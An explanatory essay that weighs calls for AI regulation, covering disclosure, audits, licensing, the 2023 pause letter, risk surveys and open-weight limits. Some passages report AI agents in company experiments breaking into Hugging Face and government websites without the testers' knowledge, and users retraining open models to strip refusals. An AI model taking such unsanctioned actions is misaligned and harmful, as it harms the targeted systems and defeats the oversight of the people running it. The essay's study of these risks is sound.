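# Are the AI safety community's calls for regulation well founded?

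## What is being asked for, and what a case for regulation must show

The AI safety community is a loose collection of researchers, campaigners and funders whose main concern is catastrophic harm from advanced artificial intelligence. Catastrophic risk means the chance of mass deaths or comparable damage. Existential risk, a narrower term, means the chance of human extinction or of a permanent loss of human control. Members of the community have asked governments for measures ranging from published safety plans to an international ban. Most of these would apply only to frontier models, which are general-purpose AI models among the most capable of their time. Few companies build such models; OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind are the best known.

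### Who is asking

*The AI safety debate is confusing* (Texas Public Radio, 2026) separates "safetyists", the researchers and advocates who publicly call for regulation, from effective altruists, members of a philanthropic movement who tend to provide the money. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of deep learning, belongs to the first group, and Holden Karnofsky, who founded the funding organisation Coefficient Giving, to the second. The line is blurry. Karnofsky now works at Anthropic and is married to its co-founder Daniela Amodei, whose brother Dario runs the company. Some of the people who ask for regulation would therefore also be subject to it, which critics emphasise.

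Members also disagree about what they want. Max Tegmark, the MIT physicist who organised a 2023 open letter for a six-month pause, thinks the community has split in two. In *Which side of the AI safety community are you in?* he describes one side as believing that superintelligence (AI more intelligent than humans in all domains) is inevitable and wanting its own company or country to build it first, and the other as opposing the race itself. Another writer, replying on the same forum in *Plan 1 and Plan 2*, calls this framing counterproductive. The Indian Express, in *The AI safety debate*, reported in September 2026 that Dario Amodei wanted AI capabilities to improve more slowly but not to stop improving, while David Krueger, a machine-learning researcher at the University of Montreal, held that "regulation is not enough" and called for an indefinite international moratorium. A legislator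 can reject Krueger's moratorium and still support the slowdown Amodei wants.

### The demands, from lightest to heaviest

Disclosure is the least demanding requirement for developers. They must publish how they assess and limit dangers, report serious incidents, and leave their staff free to warn the authorities. In *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* (December 2026), Rob Wiblin saw signs that whistleblower protection and mandatory incident reporting might win supermajorities in the US Congress. Where American states have already passed laws, the dispute is partly about preemption, in which federal law overrides state law.

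Outside audits go further, because someone other than the developer tests the model and checks the developer's claims. *To slow down or not?*, in The Straits Times, reports that Amodei wants an independent evaluator inside every frontier company.

Under liability, a developer pays after its model causes harm, and decides for itself what precautions to take against that risk. Victims can already sue, but the *International AI Safety Report 2026* explains that it is hard to trace a harm to a particular design choice, and that responsibility is spread across the model's developer, the firm that built an application on it, the firm that deployed the application, and the user.

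Limits on open weights restrict the publication of a model's trained parameters ("weights"). Once the weights are published, anyone with enough hardware can run or alter the model, and the developer cannot recall it. Such limits are a form of nonproliferation, which tries to prevent harm by restricting who can obtain a capability. The rival approach, resilience, strengthens society's defences regardless of who has the capability.

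Licensing forbids an activity, such as releasing a model, until the government permits it. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, asked for something close to this. He told Scripps News, in *Millions back demand for human control of AI as safety debate intensifies*, that before developers build a system, they should have to show "someone who can say no" that they can control it.

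Pacing means deliberately slowing frontier development without permanently stopping it. Amodei's version includes a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help build more capable AI systems. The most restrictive proposal is a ban. Texas Public Radio reports that Senator Bernie Sanders has called for an immediate pause, a permanent prohibition on superintelligence and a treaty with China.

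Actual proposals mix these. *Anthropic's Dario Amodei* (2026), a hostile commentary from Hot Air, summarises Amodei's legislative principles of November 2026 as combining risk assessments before training, public disclosure of serious incidents, mandatory testing, embedded evaluators and a government power to block both release and internal use. The first two are disclosure, the next two are audits, and the last has much the same effect as a licence. Someone who finds the whole package excessive may object only to the power to block.

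Legislators also need a way to specify which models a law covers. They usually set a compute threshold, an amount of training computation, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), above which legal duties apply. The threshold in the 2023 US debate was 10^26 FLOP, which opponents called arbitrary, according to Platformer's *The case for a little AI regulation*.

### Why the market might not be enough

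A company that sells a dangerous product risks losing its customers, so it already has a reason to be careful. In September 2026, Mark Zuckerberg, who runs Meta, made this argument against an industry-wide slowdown. He pointed out that Meta had delayed its Muse agent over safety concerns without demanding that rivals do the same, The Indian Express reports. Advocates of regulation answer that three things weaken this incentive.

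One is an externality, a harm that falls on other people and that those who cause it therefore have too little reason to avoid. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives the example of someone using an AI system to make intimate images of a person without consent. The developer and its customer both get what they wanted, while the victim is harmed. *It's Time to Regulate the AI Development Process* (MacCarthy and Beier, 2026) describes a more recent case, in which badly designed experiments at AI companies led to cyberattacks on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and on government websites in Australia and the United States. The models were unreleased, so they had no customers who could punish the developer by leaving.

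A separate problem is that companies may underinvest in safety research, because it has high upfront costs and much of its benefit goes to others, according to *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025). Suppose a company spends $50 million learning to detect when a model deceives its testers. If it publishes the method, its rivals can use it for free, and if it keeps the method secret, their models stay as dangerous as they were. Either way, the company pays the full cost but gets only part of the benefit. This would be true even if courts made every developer pay in full for the harm its own models did.

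Competition between companies can also cut testing short. Suppose two companies would each like three more months of testing, provided the other waits too. If only one waits, it loses customers and the public still gets an under-tested model from its rival, so neither waits. Noam Kolt (2024), writing in the Washington University Law Review, combines this pressure with the externality and concludes that the case for intervention is "clearly" strong, though he treats designing the intervention as the hard part.

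*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* states that researchers had predicted some prominent incidents of the past year and had known for years how to mitigate them, but that market incentives alone were not enough to avoid them. This is better evidence than theory about incentives, and it counts against Zuckerberg's argument, because one voluntary delay shows that the incentive exists but not that it is large enough. However, the incidents do not show that a law would have done better.

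A market failure is a reason to consider regulation, but the case for a particular law must also show that the law would improve on the failure, and there are reasons to doubt that any given law would. The economic model in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) has a provider whose AI model other firms adapt and sell. A minimum safety standard for the finished products never reduces what the parties invest in safety, but it can raise or lower overall welfare, and a standard that is too strict can drive the provider out of the market. The regulator in the model also has other tools, including subsidies that make safety work cheaper. In *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, Carvão, Adler and colleagues (2026) list ways regulation goes wrong in practice: it can suppress innovation, entrench the largest firms, or push activity into places with weaker rules.

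### Who objects, and why

Free-market and innovation advocates expect enormous benefits from AI and think fears about it are exaggerated. They include the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen and David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI. Many add that restrictions would let China overtake the United States, and Garry Tan, who runs the start-up incubator Y Combinator, argues that small companies could not absorb the costs, as The Standard reports in *Doomers and boosters*.

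Their most interesting argument is that the law should target harmful uses of a technology rather than its production. Arkoudas, in *AI Risks vs the Risks of Plain Bad Code*, points out that governments outlaw killing people with knives, not making knives. The nuclear regulator oversees software in reactors and the aviation regulator oversees software in aircraft, and he would treat AI the same way, problem by problem. Ritchie, Anderljung and Rachman (2025), in *From Turing to Tomorrow*, reply that many industries regulate both maker and user. A drug company must prove that its medicine is sufficiently safe, and a doctor must still prescribe it properly. AI developers can also do things that users cannot, such as change the training data or teach a model to refuse harmful requests. The knife comparison works best when a person uses the product to do harm, but in the attacks that MacCarthy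 and Beier describe there was no outside user to prosecute.

A second group of critics sees AI as an ordinary, if powerful, technology. Its leading exponents are Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, who set out the view in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025. They call catastrophic misalignment (an AI system doing grave harm in pursuit of goals its makers did not intend) a "speculative" risk, by which they mean that the true risk might be zero and that further research could show this. Nuclear war is not speculative in this sense, because nobody thinks its true risk is zero.

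The 2026 essay *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* names three features that raise the burden of proof for a measure: it acts on anticipated harm, it restricts people who are not directly responsible for the harm, and it bypasses normal lawmaking. But the essay supports transparency rules, audits, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. Its disagreement with much of the AI safety community begins with more restrictive measures, around open weights and licensing. In the Breakthrough Journal's *p(Doom) Is Stupid*, two long-standing defenders of technological progress reach a similar position. They take the dangers of AI as a tool seriously, doubt claims about machines with wills of their own, and expect the necessary remedies to be less sweeping than the alarm suggests.

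Advocates of open models care most about who may use and change the technology. A customer can run an open-weight model on its own machines, adapt it, and pay less. When the US government considered limits on these models in July 2026, the chipmaker Nvidia organised an open letter against them. *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models* (Masnick, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Google signed late and Anthropic did not sign. Max von Thun of the Open Markets Institute told Tom's Hardware that many safety views are "very genuinely held", but that the big laboratories also have a commercial position to defend against cheaper open rivals (*AI safety legislation has a conflict-of-interest problem*). Nvidia has a commercial interest too, since it sells the chips.

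The last group wants more regulation, but aimed at other problems. Researchers in AI ethics such as Timnit Gebru, a former co-lead of Google's Ethical AI team, argue that talk of extinction draws attention away from existing harms such as biased hiring tools, mass surveillance and the exploitation of workers. Virtually all critics of the 2023 open letters on AI risk shared that complaint, according to *Measuring the Machine* (2026), and some noted that several signatories ran companies that could have paused AI development. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026), in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt*, accept that rules for a few frontier companies may be necessary, but call them "wholly incomplete" without action on market concentration and data collection. The objection that other problems need attention counts against safety rules only if political attention is too limited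 for both.

### Five questions

A case for any of these demands has to answer the following.

1. Is the harm likely, and does AI add to it? What matters is marginal risk, the harm an AI model adds to what people could already do without it. A model that repeats bomb-making instructions from a public website adds little. One that coaches a novice past the step where the instructions fail adds more.
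2. Would firms and existing law leave it unaddressed? President Trump, for one, says the federal government already has "tremendous criminal and regulatory power" over AI companies, as Scripps News reports.
3. Would the measure reach it? A compute threshold, for instance, counts training. Developers can now also improve a model by spending more computation when it runs, which the threshold misses.
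4. What would it cost? The bill includes paperwork and delay, but also useful products that never appear and freedoms that people lose.
5. Who gains power from it? It may be the largest firms, through regulatory capture, the process by which a rule or regulator comes to serve the firms it governs. It may also be officials. Critics of a US model-review scheme complained that it was voluntary in name only and had no written standards, according to the Internet Governance Project's *Colliding AI Governance Narratives* (2026).

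The first four can be combined in one inequality. Let *p* be the yearly chance of a catastrophe that would not happen without AI, *H* the damage it would do, *u* the share of the danger that firms and existing law would leave in place, *r* the share of that remainder that the measure would remove, and *C* the measure's yearly cost. The measure is worth having if *p* × *u* × *r* × *H* is greater than *C*. Because the terms multiply, a measure that misses its target (*r* near zero) is worth little even if the danger is great.

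The value of a safety measure depends heavily on the chance of catastrophe, as an invented example shows. Suppose a catastrophe would do $1 trillion of damage, half the danger would remain without the measure, and the measure would remove a quarter of that remainder. If the yearly chance of catastrophe is 2%, the measure is worth up to $2.5 billion a year. At 0.02% it is worth up to $25 million, and at 20% up to $25 billion. Narayanan and Kapoor object that nobody can choose among such probabilities. An insurer can price car accidents from past accidents, and a poker player can calculate odds from the rules, but there is no such record or model for AI catastrophe, and forecasters' guesses often differ by orders of magnitude.

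They are right about the guesses, but the objection weakens some demands more than others. A disclosure rule that costs $10 million a year passes at all three figures, while a licensing system that costs $10 billion passes only at the highest. A government that rejects a licensing system because of its cost also assumes something about *p*, even if it never names a number. Narayanan and Kapoor also object on grounds of legitimacy, arguing that a liberal state should not restrict freedom based on contested beliefs that reasonable people can reject. No value of *C* fully captures that objection, or the shift of power in the fifth question.

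### Two ways to be wrong

Governments have to decide whether to regulate AI before they know how dangerous it is. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls this an "evidence dilemma", because early action may be useless or harmful and late action may leave people exposed. Some politicians would wait for more evidence. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) quotes members of Congress who opposed a California bill because there was "little scientific evidence" of mass-casualty harm from advanced models. Other people, including lawyers who favour the precautionary principle, would act sooner. On the reading in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk* (2025), that principle could in theory justify regulation even where scientists dispute whether the threat exists. Waiting can also make a technology harder to control. Carvão and colleagues describe this problem as the Collingridge dilemma,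 in which nobody knows a technology's effects while it is young, and by the time they are clear it is too entrenched to change easily.

If the harm from too much regulation can be undone and the harm from too little cannot, that is a reason to risk regulating too much. Advocates of regulation give this argument a lot of weight. Nobody can reverse human extinction, whereas the American government eventually dropped its restrictions on encryption software after court rulings and executive action. But bad rules do not always go away. Narayanan and Kapoor recall that the bombings that followed the invention of dynamite helped to expand the FBI's surveillance, and they fear a permanent growth of state power over what people may build and publish. And if rules delay a cure that AI would have produced, repealing them later does nothing for patients who died in the meantime. Too little regulation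 can also lead to too much caution later. Ritchie and colleagues cite the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, which permanently damaged public trust in nuclear power.

Reversibility therefore has to be assessed separately for each measure. The Institute for Law & AI, a legal research group, argues for keeping options open under deep uncertainty, partly because it thinks transformative AI may well arrive within ten years. An incident-reporting rule does well by that standard, because a legislature can repeal it and the reports reduce the uncertainty. A licensing agency is harder to undo because it acquires staff and precedents, and firms adapt to it. An international ban would be harder still to undo, but its supporters are trying to prevent human extinction, after which nobody could correct the mistake.

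## The 2023 call for a six-month pause

Before 2023, few people in the AI safety community campaigned to slow AI down. Katja Grace, who also runs a survey of AI researchers, listed their reasons in *Let's think about slowing down AI* (2022). A slowdown might give the lead to less careful companies and countries, agreement among rivals looked hopeless, and campaigning would antagonise friends at AI labs. Grace replied that societies often hold back valuable technologies out of caution. One of her examples is an American ban on human trials of strep A vaccines, which lasted from the 1970s to the 2000s while the infection killed about 500,000 people a year worldwide. The example supports her claim that restraint is possible, but it also shows that restraint can do serious harm.

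### The letter and the statement

Three months later, the Future of Life Institute published *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter to all AI laboratories. It asked them to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and called on governments to impose a moratorium if they did not agree quickly. The institute argued mainly that the laboratories were racing to build systems that even their makers could not understand, predict or reliably control. It also warned of propaganda and mass unemployment, and objected to unelected technology executives making such decisions for everyone.

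During the pause, laboratories and independent experts would write shared safety protocols, which outside experts would audit. Systems that followed the protocols had to be "safe beyond a reasonable doubt". The institute did not explain how a developer could meet that standard, and the footnote defending it cites a weaker one, an OECD principle that AI systems should not pose "unreasonable safety risk". The letter's other proposals included new regulators, tracking of large stocks of computing power, audits, liability for harm and public money for safety research. These proposals cover much of what advocates have asked for since.

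More than 1,100 people, including Elon Musk and Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak, had signed the letter when Fortune (2023) covered it. The count later reached 31,810. Yoshua Bengio, one of the founders of deep learning, also signed (Mila, *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*). The organisers' *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter Calling for a Pause* (Future of Life Institute, 2023) lists over 1,800 chief executives and 1,500 professors among the signatories. It also admits that some people maliciously added false names, and that not every genuine signatory agreed with the whole text.

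No leading laboratory paused. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, another nonprofit, published a one-sentence statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", alongside pandemics and nuclear war, according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*. The laboratory leaders who signed it included Sam Altman of OpenAI, Daniela Amodei of Anthropic and Lila Ibrahim of Google DeepMind, according to NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* The statement proposed no measure, so signing it did not commit them to pausing training.

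### What researchers and forecasters expect

Both texts assumed that disaster was likely enough to act on. The best-known attempt to find out whether AI researchers agree is a survey that Grace runs for the research group AI Impacts. The group conducted the latest round in December 2024 and published it in September 2026. According to *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article on the Hungarian news site Portfolio, AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses of people who had published at six leading venues in 2023. About 10% replied, and 1,580 remained after AI Impacts removed those it had invited by mistake.

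The survey asked how likely future AI progress was to cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median answer was 10% and the mean 18.3%. The median had been 5% in a survey of 2,778 researchers a year earlier, reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024).

Critics doubt that the respondents represent their field. People who worry about AI may be more willing to answer a long questionnaire about it, and Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* suggested that the 2023 round leaned towards alarm. Grace answers the main criticisms in AI Impacts' *FAQ* and argues that people underrate the method because of misunderstandings. Her sympathy for slowing AI down is a reason to read the wording of the questions closely, but it does not invalidate the answers. On the other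 side, staff at frontier companies are probably under-represented because they publish less than they used to.

The wording matters at least as much as the sample. Humanity could survive disempowerment, so the 10% figure is not an estimate of extinction alone. When researchers at University College London asked over 4,000 AI researchers an open question, "What worries you most about AI?", only 3% named existential risk, Portfolio reports. Responsible AI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* presents that result as very different from the familiar one. But the two results are compatible, because a person can give a catastrophe a 10% chance and still worry more about something that is already happening.

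The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict, collects forecasts from experts and from superforecasters, people with an exceptional record in forecasting contests. It ran a tournament in 2022 and then a smaller study of 22 people who disagreed about AI risk, described in its *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk*. Since 2025 it has run a standing panel. In spring 2026 it asked the panel about an AI catastrophe that kills at least a tenth of humanity, a question it introduces in *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*. The panel's answers below come from Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek account of a Bloomberg article. The last row comes from NDTV's report on a survey by the MIT AI Risk Initiative.

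| Who answered | Event | Estimate |
|---|---|---|
| 1,580 AI researchers, 2024 | Extinction or similar disempowerment, no date given | 10% |
| Expert panel, 2026 | AI kills at least 10% of humanity by 2030 | 0.3% |
| Expert panel, 2026 | The same by 2100 | 5% |
| Superforecasters, 2026 | AI kills at least 10% of humanity by 2030 | 0.1% |
| Superforecasters, 2026 | The same by 2100 | 2.4% |
| AI experts in the 2022 tournament | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 3% |
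| Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 0.38% |
| "Concerned" participants in the 22-person study | Existential catastrophe from AI by 2100 | 20% |
| "Sceptical" participants in the same study | The same | 0.12% |
| Over 270 experts, MIT survey | Over a million deaths or $100 billion in losses within five years, without more safeguards | 10% |

The 10% figure appears twice in the table, for very different events. Geoffrey Hinton used it for a third event in September 2026, when he told the BBC that a 10% chance of AI killing everyone within a decade did not seem unreasonable. He added, "Nobody knows how to estimate it." A politician who hears that "experts say 10%" learns little without knowing what the experts were asked.

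We can check forecasts of AI progress sooner than forecasts of catastrophe, and the progress forecasts have tended to be too slow. AI Impacts has asked in its surveys when machines will have a 50% chance of doing every task better and more cheaply than people. The answer was 2061 in the 2016 survey, 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in the latest round. But when AI Impacts asked about automating every occupation, the answer was 2098, 56 years later than the latest answer for tasks. Since occupations consist of tasks, this gap suggests that respondents do not have a settled view.

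The institute's panel has also changed its views. Its first report, *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), found that most forecasts fell far short of laboratory leaders' predictions. By 2026 the share of experts who thought AI would most likely be the "technology of the century" had risen from 38% to 53%, according to the institute's *Experts and superforecasters update their AI timelines*. In July 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute announced that AI had already crossed an epidemic-related threshold that most of its biosecurity experts had not expected it to reach before 2030.

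According to Insider.gr, both experts and superforecasters roughly doubled their estimates of the risk of catastrophe when the institute asked them to assume rapid AI progress. Underestimating the speed of AI does not prove that they underestimated its danger, but if AI keeps advancing faster than they expect, their own reasoning implies a higher risk.

### Whether such numbers can justify a law

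Narayanan and Kapoor, the two Princeton computer scientists, think governments should ignore these numbers. In *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, they argue that forecasters have neither the similar past cases nor the tested theory that could convince a sceptic. Forecasters have tried using animal extinctions and the industrial revolution as similar cases, which statisticians call a reference class, but these do not help to estimate how likely developers are to build a superintelligence or lose control of it. Scientists can estimate the danger from large asteroids because they have observed thousands of small impacts and understand the physics that connects small ones to large ones, but nobody has a comparable theory of AI development.

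She might also ask people to trust her record. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that a record on ordinary questions is almost no evidence of skill on rare events. They imagine one forecaster who always gives the true probability and another who does the same but never goes below 1%, and so greatly overstates the chance of very unlikely events. If the questions cover events of every likelihood, telling the two apart takes about a hundred million forecasts under one standard scoring rule and about a trillion under another.

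Those numbers are so large mainly because the two forecasters agree on 99% of the questions. Asking only about unlikely events would reveal the difference with far fewer questions. If 2,000 events have true chances spread evenly between 0 and 1%, about ten of them will happen, while the second forecaster expects twenty. A few thousand such questions would therefore be enough to reveal her error. The difficulty is finding that many questions that resemble human extinction and already have answers. This is the problem of the missing reference class again, and it is the strongest part of their argument.

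Narayanan and Kapoor also suspect that the estimates are too high. People who believe AI will transform the world are more likely to work on it, and forecasting attracts people who already worry about existential risk. One popular scoring rule imposes an infinite penalty on anyone who gives zero probability to something that then happens, so an unsure forecaster does better by guessing high. They accept that there are also reasons for guessing low, but they put the burden of proof on those who want to restrict freedom.

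Even the lowest forecasts could justify expensive laws if a government took them literally. The superforecasters' 0.1% by 2030 is about 0.02% a year. A tenth of humanity is roughly 800 million people, and if each life is worth $1 million, which is less than American regulators assume, the damage is $800 trillion. If, as in the earlier example, half the danger would remain without a measure and the measure would remove a quarter of that half, it would be worth $20 billion a year to the world. The quarter is a guess too, and probably far too generous for a six-month pause. Narayanan and Kapoor compare this kind of reasoning to Pascal's wager, in which an infinite stake makes even a tiny probability decisive.

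One reader of Narayanan and Kapoor's essay replied that uncertainty also weakens the case against restrictions. Narayanan and Kapoor assert that restricting AI development would probably increase existential risk, but that is also a forecast about an unprecedented event. Counting the people AI has killed so far would not settle the matter either. In *Eight reasons that existential risk estimates are so uncertain*, titotal observes that the count would suggest a tiny risk, but only from today's systems, and the worry is about future ones.

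A government that rejects a measure as too costly still assumes something about the risk, even if it declines to name a number. A product manager at the forecasting site Metaculus adds, in *A case for nuanced risk assessment*, that stating probabilities at least makes it possible to hold people to account later. A forecast of 30% for a development in 2026 can be compared with what happens, which is hard to do with "a serious risk" because the phrase can mean almost anything.

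Narayanan and Kapoor's alternative is to choose policies that help even if the danger is negligible. Incident reporting could pass that test because it also uncovers ordinary failures. A pause would fail it, since its drawbacks are certain and nearly all its benefit depends on the danger being real. But the test is biased towards doing too little. The same reader asked why governments should not also check that their policies would be good enough if the risk turned out to be high.

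Another reader pointed out a problem for both sides, which is that an estimate of the risk of catastrophe already includes a guess about what companies and governments will do to prevent it. Climate scientists can compare a policy with a world that does nothing about emissions. AI has no equally clear baseline, because a company that wants to sell a reliable product will do some safety work anyway. The MIT survey at least specified that nobody would add more safeguards. Most of the other estimates in the table depend on what each respondent assumed about safeguards, so they cannot show how much difference a law would make.

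*Dark Speculation* (Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues, 2025) proposes a way to improve on bare guesses. One team would write detailed stories of possible catastrophes, and insurance underwriters working separately would estimate how likely and how costly each one was. The teams would repeat the process so that they overlooked fewer possible disasters. American terrorism insurance offers a precedent. The government has asked insurers what they would lose if a car bomb spread radioactive caesium from a particular street corner in Atlanta, though this has never happened. But in that exercise insurers assume the attack happens and estimate only the damage, while the dispute about AI is over how likely a catastrophe is.

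The essay in the Breakthrough Journal argues that extinction is the wrong standard. It cites a 2025 study by RAND, a research organisation, which ruled out extinction through nuclear war because there are too few working warheads, even though hundreds of millions or billions of people could die. Governments still have reason to prevent such a war. This is a good objection to the one-sentence statement, but a weaker one to the 2026 panel, which was asked about catastrophes well short of extinction.

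The essay also calls misalignment incoherent because people use the word both when a model obeys a request for a bioweapon and when it disobeys an instruction not to hack. The two uses are consistent if misalignment means departing from what the developer intended, since the developer wanted the model to refuse the request and follow the instruction. The essay is right that people disagree about whose intentions a model should serve, which is a harder question.

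Lind (2026), in *'AI extinction' is the new Covid panic*, does not dispute any estimate of the risk. He argues that existing law, with some changes, is adequate, and that there is no "one" AI to regulate, only tools with different uses in fields such as medicine and defence. He quotes Lina Khan, a former head of the Federal Trade Commission, who wrote that law enforcers can already charge companies for releasing dangerous products. But in the same passage, Khan also supports pursuing new efforts alongside existing law. Prosecution after the event can deter a company from causing a harm it expects to survive, but it is much less useful against a catastrophe that would leave no functioning courts.

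### Whether extinction talk distracts from present harms

The letter cites one of the critics who accuse it of distracting from present harms. Its first footnote begins with "On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots", a 2021 paper on the harms of large language models by Emily Bender, Timnit Gebru and two colleagues. Gebru thinks that talk of extinction draws attention away from harms that people already suffer. *Red teaming existential risk from AI* makes the same objection in economic terms, criticising a preference for long-range forecasts over costs we can observe today.

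The Future of Life Institute replied that the two concerns are compatible, and pointed to its support for the EU's AI Act and for federal action against misleading claims about AI. The AI Impacts survey suggests that many researchers share both. Respondents' median estimate of the chance of extinction or disempowerment was 10%. Asked about the next thirty years, 83% said the spread of deepfakes and other false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, compared with 46% for powerful AI with badly set goals.

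That shows a person can hold both worries. It does not show how concern about extinction affects newspaper coverage or legislators' time, which is the critics' main complaint. A bill on hiring tools or surveillance that failed because legislators took up extinction instead would support that complaint, as would an experiment in which people cared less about present harms after reading about extinction. The critics already have a fair point about the pause itself. By the institute's own account, it would have left every product on the market untouched, so it would not have helped someone a biased hiring tool had rejected. The letter's requests for audits and liability could have helped that person.

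### Whether the warnings sped AI up

Landau-Taylor (2025), in *The Failed Strategy of Artificial Intelligence Doomers*, accuses the AI safety community of causing the race it complains about. Peter Thiel, DeepMind's first investor, met its founder at an event held by a group founded by the AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. Jaan Tallinn, a leading donor to AI safety, also invested early. OpenAI's founders were inspired by Yudkowsky's arguments and, more immediately, by a conference held by the Future of Life Institute itself. In 2017 Open Philanthropy, the funder now called Coefficient Giving, gave OpenAI $30 million. Dario and Daniela Amodei later left OpenAI to found Anthropic, citing safety.

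Alexander (2026), in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, unintentionally strengthens this account. To refute the theory that companies invented the danger to promote their products, he shows that Dario Amodei was discussing the risk of superintelligence destroying humanity in 2013, before he worked in the technology industry. This is good evidence that Amodei was sincere, but it also makes him an example of someone who feared AI and went on to build it.

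It is much harder to show that AI would have arrived substantially later without the warnings. Someone else might have funded DeepMind, and companies unconcerned about extinction had strong commercial reasons to pursue the same research. Landau-Taylor's evidence is most persuasive for DeepMind, which came first and needed early money, and less so for Anthropic, which joined a race that had already begun.

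Even if he is right about the past, a law might not have the same effect as a warning. He therefore predicts that a government convinced that AI decides the future will develop it for military purposes instead of stopping it. He also argues that a delay helps only if people use it to make better decisions, and that American institutions are getting worse at that. The only way of making better decisions that he credits to advocates of slowing down is Yudkowsky's plan to wait for breakthroughs in enhancing human intelligence. That overstates his case, because the institute also had a plan for using the time. But the institute conceded in its FAQ that the governance work would "undoubtedly take longer than 6 months".

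### What each side got right

The signatories described the race well. The institute guessed in 2023 that the laboratories wanted a pause but felt unable to stop alone. In September 2026 Dario Amodei asked for a coordinated slowdown, and Altman told OpenAI's staff that he was open to one. The signatories' worry about control has become more concrete since OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face without the knowledge of the people running the test. Chivers (2026) reports in *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning* that Paul Christiano, a safety researcher who left OpenAI in 2021, now sees a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control in the very near term.

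The critics were right that GPT-4 was a poor threshold for a pause. Developers have since released far more powerful models, and none has caused a catastrophe on the scale the signatories feared. But the absence of such a catastrophe is weak evidence about the overall danger. Even if the chance of one had been 2% a year, the world would have had about a 93% chance of avoiding it over the next three and a half years.

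Researchers in general did not want a pause either. When AI Impacts asked them in late 2024 which pace of development would make them most optimistic, 34% chose faster, 29% the current pace and 34% slower. *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports a later survey in which more than half favoured slowing or stopping frontier development. Opinion may have shifted after the summer's incidents, but the difference could also come from the surveys' questions or respondents.

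The proposal's biggest weakness was that laboratories could have resumed training six months after March 2023, whether or not anyone had finished the safety protocols. A better proposal would have specified the capability that made a model dangerous and the test its developer had to pass before continuing.

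## Limits on open-weight models to prevent biological and cyber attacks

People who want limits on open-weight models worry mainly that a published model will help someone make a biological weapon or break into important computer systems. They are more specific about the danger than the pause letter was.

A developer that sells access to a closed model keeps the weights on its own machines, so it can watch for suspicious requests, cut off a customer, and strengthen the safeguards when someone gets around them. It loses these abilities when it publishes the weights. Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, call publication irreversible for this reason. Users can also retrain an open model until it stops refusing harmful requests.

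A hospital can run an open model on its own computers without sending patient records to an AI company. A scientist can repeat an experiment with the same open model years later, whereas companies regularly retire closed models. Limits on publishing model weights would take away some of these benefits, so supporters of limits have to show that open weights add enough danger to justify the loss.

### The marginal-risk test

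Early warnings often left that comparison out. *Open-Sourcing Highly Capable Foundation Models* (Seger, Dreksler and colleagues, 2023) described how people might use open models for disinformation, email scams and attacks on critical infrastructure. Kapoor and colleagues point out that all of these already happen without open models. They propose a six-step test, which works as follows for a biological attack.

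1. Identify the threat, including who the attackers are and what resources they have. A novice working alone needs different help from a trained biologist.
2. Estimate the risk that exists without open models. Websites and scientific papers already contain a lot of information about dangerous pathogens.
3. Describe the existing defences, such as restrictions on dangerous materials and equipment.
4. Look for evidence that open models add to the risk despite those defences.
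5. Ask how easily society could defend itself against the added risk, for example by screening more orders for synthetic DNA.
6. State the assumptions and uncertainties, such as how quickly models will improve.

Kapoor and colleagues applied the test to seven earlier studies and found six of them incomplete. Those six had not shown that open models increase the danger, though they may still be right about the danger itself. Some of the test's 25 authors worked for Meta and Hugging Face, which had an interest in open models, but the test does not always favour openness. Kapoor and colleagues also used it on fake sexual images of real people and found a considerable marginal risk, because users can adapt an open image model to a particular person and run it on a phone.

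How much risk an open model adds depends on what it is compared with. Comparing it with web search measures the risk added by AI, while comparing it with a closed model measures the risk added by releasing the weights. Regulators would also need to keep the comparison fixed over time. If each new open model made an attack 10% easier than the previous one did, every release would look harmless next to its predecessor, but after ten releases the attack would be about 2.6 times as easy.

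*Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) finds that most evaluations still make no systematic comparison of either kind. It adds that a comparison at release cannot settle how much harm a model will do, because users may later retrain it. The test's designers also admit that it does not weigh the benefits of openness against the risks and cannot cover dangers that nobody has thought of.

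### What AI adds to a biological attack

Early studies found that AI gave would-be biological attackers little extra help. According to Kapoor and colleagues, RAND reported in 2024 that language models did not significantly increase access to the information needed for a biological attack, compared with the internet alone. The models tested are long out of date, so that result is now mostly of historical interest. The study also covered only planning on paper and left out the laboratory work.

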